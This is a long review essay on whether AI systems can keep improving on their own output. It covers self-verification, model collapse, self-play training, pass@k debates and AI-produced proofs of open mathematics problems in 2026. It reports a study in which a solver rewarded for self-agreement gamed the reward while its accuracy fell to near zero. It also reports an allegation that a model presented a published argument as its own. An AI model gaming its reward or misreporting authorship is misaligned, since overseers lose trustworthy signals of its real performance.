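Some mistakes persisted anyway. A model classified most of the unsolved cases as failures to use clear and correct feedback. The team looked for a cause but found no link with the solving model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of steps in the problem. The questions that remained unsolved also differed between models. Discarding answers that the solving model had already tried helped, but not enough to reach the target.

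Some of these failures may reflect inability rather than the stubbornness that "friction" suggests. A student who can't do long multiplication may still get the answer wrong after someone points out the faulty line. In either case, a system can receive relevant, correct input and still stop improving.

### What training for long reasoning has changed

Most of the models in Song and colleagues' experiments wrote a short solution and stopped. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length often check their work along the way. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

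Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy would rise if a solver kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. The older models gained something from checking themselves. Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models gained almost nothing, though they were much better at solving the problems. The team suggests that these models had already checked their answers while working them out. A small generation-verification gap is therefore harder to interpret than it was in 2024, because it can mean either that a model is bad at checking answers or that it already checked them while solving the problem.

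They also found that reasoning training made Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and that checkers were generally more lenient towards solutions that resembled their own. Models from a different family caught more mistakes. A group of different models could therefore correct some errors that copies of one model would all miss, even in a closed loop. They would still share any misconception common in the text they all learned from.

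A model can be good at solving problems without being good at judging solutions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a large reasoning model, notes that even advanced models often struggle to assess their own work when they don't have the correct answer. The model's developers made self-checking a separate task during reinforcement learning, and the model learned faster and solved problems better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that training a model to judge solutions also makes it better at catching errors partway through its own reasoning. Training a model only to produce solutions barely improved its judgement and sometimes made it worse.

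Revision can also improve answers further when the checker is trained. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a trained checker made repeated revision 14 times as effective on hard reasoning problems. With enough checking, Qwen3 8B beat Qwen3 32B, a model four times its size. Training with the checker's help also improved the solver by 30% beyond the point where ordinary reinforcement learning had leveled off.

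These results suggest that the 2023 finding reflected how developers trained models at the time rather than a fixed limit. But they don't show that the models' judgement is independent of outside help, because a model that catches its own mistakes today may be applying what it learned from thousands of outside corrections during reinforcement learning.

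## Training on one's own output, with and without an outside check

In the simplest form of self-training, a model writes a large body of text and its successor learns to predict all of it, with no filtering for quality. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) used this process to argue against runaway self-improvement. A revised version, by Zenil and two co-authors, reworked the mathematics and dropped the main claim.

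### Pure imitation

Let Q be the model's probability distribution over texts and R its successor's. Training scores R by its loss, the average of −log R(x) over texts x that Q wrote. This loss has two parts:

loss(R) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how varied Q's output is and doesn't depend on R. KL(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R differs from Q. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

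Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 30%. On the model's own answers, an exact copy has a loss of 0.88 bits, while a successor that is right 90% of the time has a loss of 1.10 bits, so training would favor the copy. The loss penalizes every departure from the original, including improvements. Sharpening avoids this because it trains only on answers the model rates highly.

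With unlimited text, then, pure imitation changes nothing. Real training uses a limited number of texts, N. We can measure diversity by the probability V that two independent outputs differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If the successor exactly reproduces the frequencies in the sample, then on average

V(next) = (1 − 1/N) × V(now)

In the example, V is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. A sample of ten answers would lower it to 0.378 on average. With 1,000 answers per generation, V would take about 693 generations to halve.

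This process doesn't favor the right answer, whose share rises or falls by chance in each generation, much as gene frequencies drift in a small population. If N stays the same, one answer eventually replaces all the others, and there is a 30% chance that it will be the wrong one. Rare outputs usually disappear first. An output with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and once absent, it can never return in this simple model. A real network is less predictable, since it generalizes from its sample and may still produce outputs that the sample lacked.

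### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, first lose the unusual parts of the original data and eventually lose most of its variety. Researchers call this loss model collapse.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models don't collapse if developers keep the original data and add each generation's text to it, instead of replacing the old text with the new.

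The simple model shows why keeping the old data works so well. Suppose the pool starts with N texts written by people, and each generation adds N more. The generation that brings the pool to *k* times its original size removes a fraction 1/(N*k*²) of the diversity on average. For *k* = 2, 3, 4 and so on, these fractions add up to about 0.645/N. Keeping the old data therefore loses less diversity over an unlimited number of generations than replacing it loses in one. But it only preserves variety, since the added texts contain nothing new apart from random variation.

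### How much outside data is enough

The early-2026 version of Zenil's paper claimed that a model must collapse if the share of outside data in its training tends to zero. Outside data included feedback from the environment and answers approved by an independent checker. Zenil argued that popular accounts of an intelligence explosion assume AI will need less and less outside data, so the improvement they predict could not last.

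The revised version withdraws the claim with the help of a simple mixture model. Let P be the true distribution and αₜ the share of outside data in round *t*, counting from zero. If samples are unlimited and the successor learns its training mixture perfectly, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error, Qₜ − P, by 1 − αₜ. The table compares two schedules in which the share of outside data tends to zero.

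| Rounds completed | Error left if the share is 1/(*t* + 2) | Error left if the share is 1/(*t* + 2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The error shrinks to zero if the share is 1/(*t* + 2), but half of it remains forever if the share is 1/(*t* + 2)². This is because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.645. Many small corrections can therefore be enough to eliminate the error if they don't shrink too fast.

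With limited samples, random errors also enter in every round. Zenil and colleagues show that the model still converges on the truth if the share of outside data is 1/(*t* + 2) and the total number of samples in each round is (*t* + 2)². The number of outside samples is then *t* + 2, which grows every round. Their share tends to zero only because the model's own output grows even faster. The example refutes the original claim about shares, but it doesn't show that a shrinking amount of outside data is enough. The survey of self-improvement by Chen and colleagues still cites the original claim.

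The revised paper also reports a small experiment with a search program instead of a language model. Each of 48 hidden rules produced a string of bits, and the program received the first eight bits and searched for rules that fit them. In the closed version, it predicted another bit, added its prediction to the evidence and repeated this for 14 cycles. It then predicted later bits with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. When it received one true bit per cycle instead, accuracy reached 99%, or 100% if it could request the bit whose value was most uncertain.

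In all three versions, the program's chosen rule fitted its accumulated evidence perfectly, so a perfect fit did not indicate progress. The closed version had little chance of finding the right rule, however, because eight bits were not enough to identify it. Its result shows what happens when evidence is missing, but is less informative about tasks where the evidence is sufficient and the difficulty is working out what follows from it.

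### Self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from a network with random weights. In each position, a search program used the network's estimates to look ahead and choose a move. At the end of each game, the rules determined the result. Training then adjusted the network to favor the moves the search had chosen and to predict the results of games. A better network made the next search stronger, and because the same network played both sides, its opponent improved at the same rate.

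A language model can do something similar by setting itself problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set and solve programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The loop works like this:

1. The model reads a few earlier tasks and writes a different one.
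2. A code runner executes the program in the Python language. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise, the result becomes the correct answer.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and the code runner checks each attempt.
4. A correct solution earns a reward of 1. Setting the task earns 1 minus the success rate, or nothing if the model always succeeds or always fails.
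5. Training adjusts the weights according to both rewards.

The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say they wanted tasks of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward to tasks the model nearly always fails. If the model makes eight attempts at each task, the reward is 0.875 for a task it solves once and 0.5 for one it solves four times.

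A coding version of Qwen2.5 7B improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, even though the loop contained no ordinary mathematics problems. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks similar to those in training, the smallest model leveled off after about 200 steps, while the others kept improving.

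It is less clear how much of this was new ability. After self-play, the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5 7B scored about 46.8% overall. An instruction-tuned model from the same family, which Qwen's developers had already released, scored 46.7% without any self-play. Self-play may therefore have brought out much of what ordinary training also brings out. Llama 3.1 8B, which started with very little mathematical ability, gained only 3.2 points.

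In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe several successors. R-Zero trains a "Challenger" and a "Solver" that start as copies of the same base model, and Agent0 extends the idea to tasks that require tools. Other systems propose mathematical statements and try to prove them. Chen and colleagues find that self-play works very well where a program can check the answers. But the models that set the tasks tend to settle on a narrow range of tasks that earn the reward, which leaves the solvers with little new to learn.

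### What the code runner contributes

The code runner in such a loop both rejects bad tasks and marks answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *Survive or Collapse*. Their model learned to predict the output of programs it had written. Some runs filtered out programs that failed or gave inconsistent results, while others accepted almost every program. The reward for predictions also varied. In some runs, a prediction earned a reward if it matched the true output. In others, the model predicted each output 16 times, and each prediction earned more if more of the others agreed with it, whether or not they were right.

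The model's accuracy was about 14% before training. The table shows where it ended up.

| Basis of the solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The true output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agreement among the solver's own answers | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Without the filter, the task pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, for instance because Python stores some collections in an unpredictable order. Such programs have no single right answer, so even rewards based on actual output became useless. When the reward depended on agreement, the solver learned to agree with itself regardless of the question. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum, but its accuracy was close to zero.

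The 67% is the most surprising figure because, in one of the runs that reached it, neither the solver's reward nor the task-setter's used the true output. The code runner only threw out bad questions, which worked almost as well as marking every answer. A loop can therefore work with very little outside checking, at least on questions with definite answers.

That small amount has to be reliable, though. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions did not fall until the filter let through a much larger share, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have noticed the problem late. Even the stable runs eventually stopped improving, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the model's limited ability to invent new problems.

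A reliable outside check doesn't guarantee stable training either. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes reinforcement learning on code in which accuracy rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward did test whether the code was correct.

### Whether fixed rules are an external input

Absolute Zero's full title describes its method as using "zero data", but the system uses a code runner for every task. Whether the code runner counts as external input is partly a matter of definition, but the answer affects which conclusions the work supports about what AI can do alone.

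The argument for counting the check as an outside input is that the model can't change the verdicts by believing something else. Zenil and colleagues take this view, saying that self-play is not closed because the rules and the result of a game stay the same whatever the player thinks. Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs show how badly a loop can go wrong without this kind of correction. Neither AlphaZero nor Absolute Zero is a closed loop in the strict sense.

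The argument against counting a code runner as an outside check is that its fixed rules are part of the starting conditions. Its results, like a proof checker's verdicts, follow from the program and those rules, so they add no information. The model even learns to work out the results itself when it practices predicting outputs. Schaul accordingly puts a proof checker inside his closed system. On this view, AlphaZero went from knowing nothing about good play to beating every human player without any input after it started.

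AlphaZero shows that lasting progress does not always need fresh data from people or experiments. It does not refute the narrower claim that progress needs a test independent of the system's own evaluations, because it had such a test in every game. This requirement is easy to meet in chess, where the rules determine the result, and in formal mathematics, where a checker can verify every step. It is harder to meet in ordinary programming, where a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong, and in choosing research questions, where no fixed rule can determine whether a question is worth asking.

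Chen and colleagues roughly rank the available checks, with proof checkers first, then running code, then models trained or instructed to act as judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They find that the systems with the most convincing improvement use checks near the top of this ranking, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

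Even with a reliable check, reinforcement learning may only make a model more consistent at tasks it could already do occasionally. If so, progress would end once the model could do all those tasks reliably. If reinforcement learning also adds new abilities, each round of training could enable the model to solve harder problems.

Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

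pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its single-attempt average is 6%, but its average chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is nearly 100%. After training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and the harder one only 0.01% of the time. Its single-attempt average rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to about 51%, because the model now has only about a 2.5% chance of solving the harder problem in 256 attempts.

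*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in several model families. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's results on the competition mathematics problems it was training on.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
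| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On separate test problems, the single-attempt score rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems from the two 2024 AIME contests, an untrained version solved 23 with enough attempts and a trained version solved 19, all of which the untrained version also solved.

With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model had one for four of six. The pattern also appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible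 to pass all the tests by guessing.

They suggest that language models differ from game-playing programs because there are too many possible texts to explore at random. Training has to start from what the base model tends to write, and attempts that differ greatly from that are mostly nonsense and get no reward. By contrast, a model that learned from an outside input, the written reasoning of a stronger model, could solve more problems than before.

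Later work has found the same trade-off in newer models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3 14B raised its single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses mainly to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts per training round, 92% of rounds will contain no correct solution. Training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds a right one.

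### New abilities hidden by the average

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that it had been able to solve became unsolvable.

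They blame most of the losses on training that continues after it has stopped being useful. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, so it would almost certainly solve it in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it narrows the model's range of solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the single-attempt score on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

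When the team trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. But a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time would still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so the base model could probably already solve some of the "new" problems on rare occasions.

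*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Long solutions require many correct steps, and the probability of getting them all right falls exponentially with their number. Suppose a solution has 200 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about seven times in ten billion attempts. If training raises the accuracy per step to 99%, the model will succeed about 13% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it had practically no chance of solving before.

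On long problems, then, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers the dispute unresolved, but suggests that training mostly sharpens what the base model can already do well and may produce new behavior on problems near the limit of its ability.

The choice of problems therefore matters, because a model learns little from problems it always solves and gets no correct examples from those it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A model that sets its own tasks would have to keep producing such a sequence, and Pu and colleagues' stable runs leveled off because their model could not.

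## Open mathematical problems solved by AI

Mathematics is a fair test of whether a language model stops making progress when its only new input is its own text, because finding a proof requires no new facts about the world. In 2026, language models solved hundreds of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, with very different amounts of help. How much each success counts against the claim that models stall without new inputs depends on who chose the problem, who chose the approach and what checked the answer.

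### The unit distance conjecture

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had already solved them. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, and the company withdrew its claim to have solved one other. Staff intervened manually in some attempts.

Three months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of 1 has about 2*n* such pairs, since each point has four neighbors and each pair uses two points. If the spacing is one fifth, each point has 12 others at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the grid has about 6*n* pairs.

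Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the best grids, and specifically that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

OpenAI made the discovery while evaluating the model, so its staff had chosen the problem, but the model found the approach. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that the company called this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to its subfield. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

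### Ten results in August

On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of its Astra model. One concerned groups, sets of objects that combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is "sofic", meaning roughly that finite systems can approximate it. The model constructed a group that is not sofic.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000. The model produced the mathematical arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then translated each one into Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the published files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

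According to OpenAI, the model wrote the Lean version of each argument after it had found the argument. The proof checker's results on those files therefore confirmed the solutions but were not an outside input to the search for them.

### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published its largest batch, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). A family can include a main result along with its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of families is the best guide to how many separate advances OpenAI was reporting. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which left 719 (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). Understanding AI reports 706 results, which matches neither manuscript total.

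Not all of the 372 are complete solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a review from four days after the release, reports that OpenAI claimed a full solution for 63% of them (about 234) and a solution of special cases for another 27% (about 100).

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. In September, by contrast, OpenAI used a large swarm of agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

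The best-known result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was an exception to this procedure. Riemann's zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where it equals zero determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a simple estimate. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that their real part is always ½. Until October, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The model proved there are none with real parts above ⅞.

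The error in the prime estimate is therefore at most about *x*^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. The full hypothesis would reduce that limit to about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, the two limits are 100 trillion and 100 million.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, went from one of OpenAI's results to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in less than seven weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note in which Alpöge announced the proof on November 20. The note's timeline runs from the OpenAI result on October 6 to a more general version of the hypothesis on November 16. The work therefore drew on another company's AI as well as on a person.

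Alpöge chose the problem, which he had dreamed of solving since college, and the starting point, a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved a statement like Riemann's in a simpler setting, where the task is to bound the number of solutions to an equation. His method constructs a polynomial that is zero *m* times over at every solution, just as (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most *D*/*m* solutions, or 20 if *D* = 1,000 and *m* = 50.

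Testing for repeated zeros involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge had steered the work towards this idea through a simpler problem he already understood. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, it suggested √*X* links, or 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

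They published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, and others have since shortened it to 76,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

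| Case | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach | What checked the result | How new the ideas seem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | OpenAI | The model | Outside mathematicians | Known techniques, which some experts nevertheless found ingenious |
| Ten Astra results (August) | OpenAI | The model | Lean, after the model had found the arguments | At least two rely on ideas from recent papers |
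| October release | OpenAI, from known open problems | The model in nearly all cases | Lean for 42%, and human readers for some of the rest | Varied, from familiar ideas to a new construction |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge | Alpöge, with key steps from Claude | Lean, which two independent groups ran again | Too early to say |

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these problems, but it is weak evidence of what a model can do without hints, because Alpöge supplied many. The October results are less well known but much more relevant.

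### Counting the failures

In August, OpenAI described its ten results as a selection and did not say how many problems it had tried. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the team had also tried other major problems without success, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The $2,000 figure covers only the solutions, so the cost per solution is higher once the failures are included.

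OpenAI was more open in October, saying that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 families therefore suggest a success rate of about 9%, or 6% for full solutions. Both figures are rough because OpenAI published only the manuscripts it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved more problems. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45%. Such rates probably depend as much on the list of problems as on the model.

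OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how often the model offered a wrong proof, which would help show how well it judges its own work. If it produced 372 correct proofs and reported failure on every other problem, it would be an excellent judge. If it claimed to solve all 4,000 problems, people and Lean would have done most of the judging by finding the correct proofs.

The small number of errors found is some evidence that the model checks its work well. Only 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, yet by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn just three of the 722 manuscripts and repaired 14. Mowshowitz argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more if the model checked its work badly. He adds that the published summaries of its reasoning show it spending a large share of its effort on verification. However, mathematicians had only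 four days to read hundreds of papers, and OpenAI may have removed bad proofs before publication.

In *Slopocalypse* (2026), Peter Woit calls the release a disorganized mess, points out that some of the proofs were wrong, and accuses OpenAI of carpet-bombing mathematics to collect as many solved problems as it could. He thinks mathematicians really want new understanding, and that solved problems are only a stand-in for it. Even if he is right about that, the low success rate doesn't mean the correct proofs were luck, because 4,000 attempts at random text would not produce one valid proof of a hard theorem.

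A list of problems fixed in advance would give a more reliable success rate, because nobody could choose the problems after seeing what a model had solved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes such a list in *About FrontierMath*. The list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, sorts unsolved problems by how significant mathematicians consider them, and Epoch presents it as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. AI had solved two of the problems by about the time of the August results, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

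*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, when AI was producing many results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The ranking doesn't depend on what any company chose to try or publish, but it measures how much attention a problem gets, which is not quite the same as how hard it is.

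### What the October prompt told the model

According to Mowshowitz, the model was prompted to give a complete solution to each problem, even if the problem was "open". A sceptic might regard this as a hint, since it implies that a solution can be found.

If OpenAI used the same wording for every problem, the instruction can't have been a hint about any particular one. It was equally encouraging about the roughly 3,600 problems that produced nothing publishable. Such encouragement doesn't help a model identify which problems can be solved, although it may lead the model to make more attempts.

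Persuading a model to keep trying an open problem may matter a great deal, because its training data is full of statements that such problems are unsolved and that experts have failed at them for decades. A model that imitates this text will tend to explain why a problem is hard and stop there. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up on the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for half a century, and the model proved it.

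In August, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude went through 650 failed ideas with the help of 60 sub-agents, while the people involved offered only encouragement, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did prove something new about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct of the original request. By contrast, the conversations that Kong and colleagues studied had no problem to solve, and they settled down.

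Encouragement is still input, and a strictly closed loop wouldn't receive any after it started. But encouragement contains no mathematics, and a short program could supply it automatically. If a model needs only encouragement to keep going, developers can train away its tendency to stop early, and that tendency isn't a limit on what the model can work out.

News that a problem has been solved is a more informative hint. If about one problem in 11 is within a model's reach, learning that a certain problem is among them provides log₂(4,000/372), or about 3.4 bits, of information. A solver then knows that the effort will be worthwhile, though not which method to use. After OpenAI's August announcement, people using an ordinary chat window got two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove that non-sofic groups exist. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the solution had been within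 reach for some time and that nobody had asked for it.

All of this relies on OpenAI's description of how it ran the model. Leech and colleagues note that the company published the prompts for only ten of the results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland considers the single-prompt claim unverified until others can repeat the process. Woit asks whether the model could have had access to mathematicians' private work, though he offers no proof. If the training data included unpublished notes, they would be a much bigger hint than anything in the prompt.

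### How original the proofs are

In July, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that inventing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Experts who read the August proofs found examples of known techniques in them. The proof about packing spheres in high dimensions depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, according to *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* in Scientific American. The model presented the argument as its own, and Miller accuses OpenAI of plagiarism. The key step in the proof about non-sofic groups combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

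The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis also draws on ideas that look familiar to specialists. According to Hindustan Times, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says it uses many things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or "mental capacity" to put together. The model's paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet Keating had never expected to see the result proved in his lifetime.

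Some mathematicians saw more than recombination in the unit distance proof and took it as evidence that AI can have original and ingenious ideas. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. This is better evidence of originality than a first impression, because a trick that worked only for the unit distance problem would not have helped them. OpenAI's list of follow-up papers includes a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

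The strongest testimony concerns the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI's October release included its model's proof of the conjecture and a version in Lean. A unique game is a puzzle in which you color many objects, following rules about pairs of them. Each rule fixes the color of one object given the color of the other. If some coloring obeys every rule, you can find it easily by choosing one object's color and following the rules. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard if even the best coloring breaks a few rules. Unless P = NP, no efficient method could distinguish a puzzle with enough colors in which you can obey 99% of the rules from one in which you can't obey even 1%.

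Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career before the model found one. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by her husband, Scott Aaronson, reports her saying that the model's proof uses a completely new construction. Few people know the existing approaches better, and she had no obvious reason to exaggerate the proof's novelty.

At first glance, Keating thought the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis used "completely different ingredients" from the proof of the partial result. That doesn't necessarily mean the ingredients are new to mathematics. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts are both decades old. Terence Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. The early descriptions fit the second possibility better, but James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it's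 too soon to tell how much of the proof is new theory.

A model can sometimes make progress on a problem by avoiding a step that had blocked mathematicians. In 1970, mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions remained open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, as Leech and colleagues explain. It depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would also affect this one.

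The wider record doesn't support playing down the results on the grounds that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can come from clever searching and are often easy to check. Only 78 of the 372 October families, or 21%, are counterexamples. Among the 300 most discussed problems in djbinder's analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. One AI result that was a counterexample came in July, when Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that a colleague had suggested, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

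The dispute over originality matters less than it seems to for the claim that models stall without new input. Even if a proof only combines ideas already in the literature, the model reached a new and valuable result using what it had learned in training. If the proof also contains a new idea, the model produced that idea without being given it. Originality matters more for how long models can keep finding new results, since existing techniques may solve only a limited share of the remaining problems.

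### How far a problem statement can take a model

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. The thousand-round conversations that Kong and colleagues recorded contained at most 600,000 tokens each, with three copies each writing up to 200 tokens per round. By that estimate, the October model produced more text per problem than there was in any of these conversations, which settled into a narrow range, and its text included a proof nobody had found before. Some of the model's text may have come from separate parallel attempts, so a single line of reasoning could be much shorter than the total.

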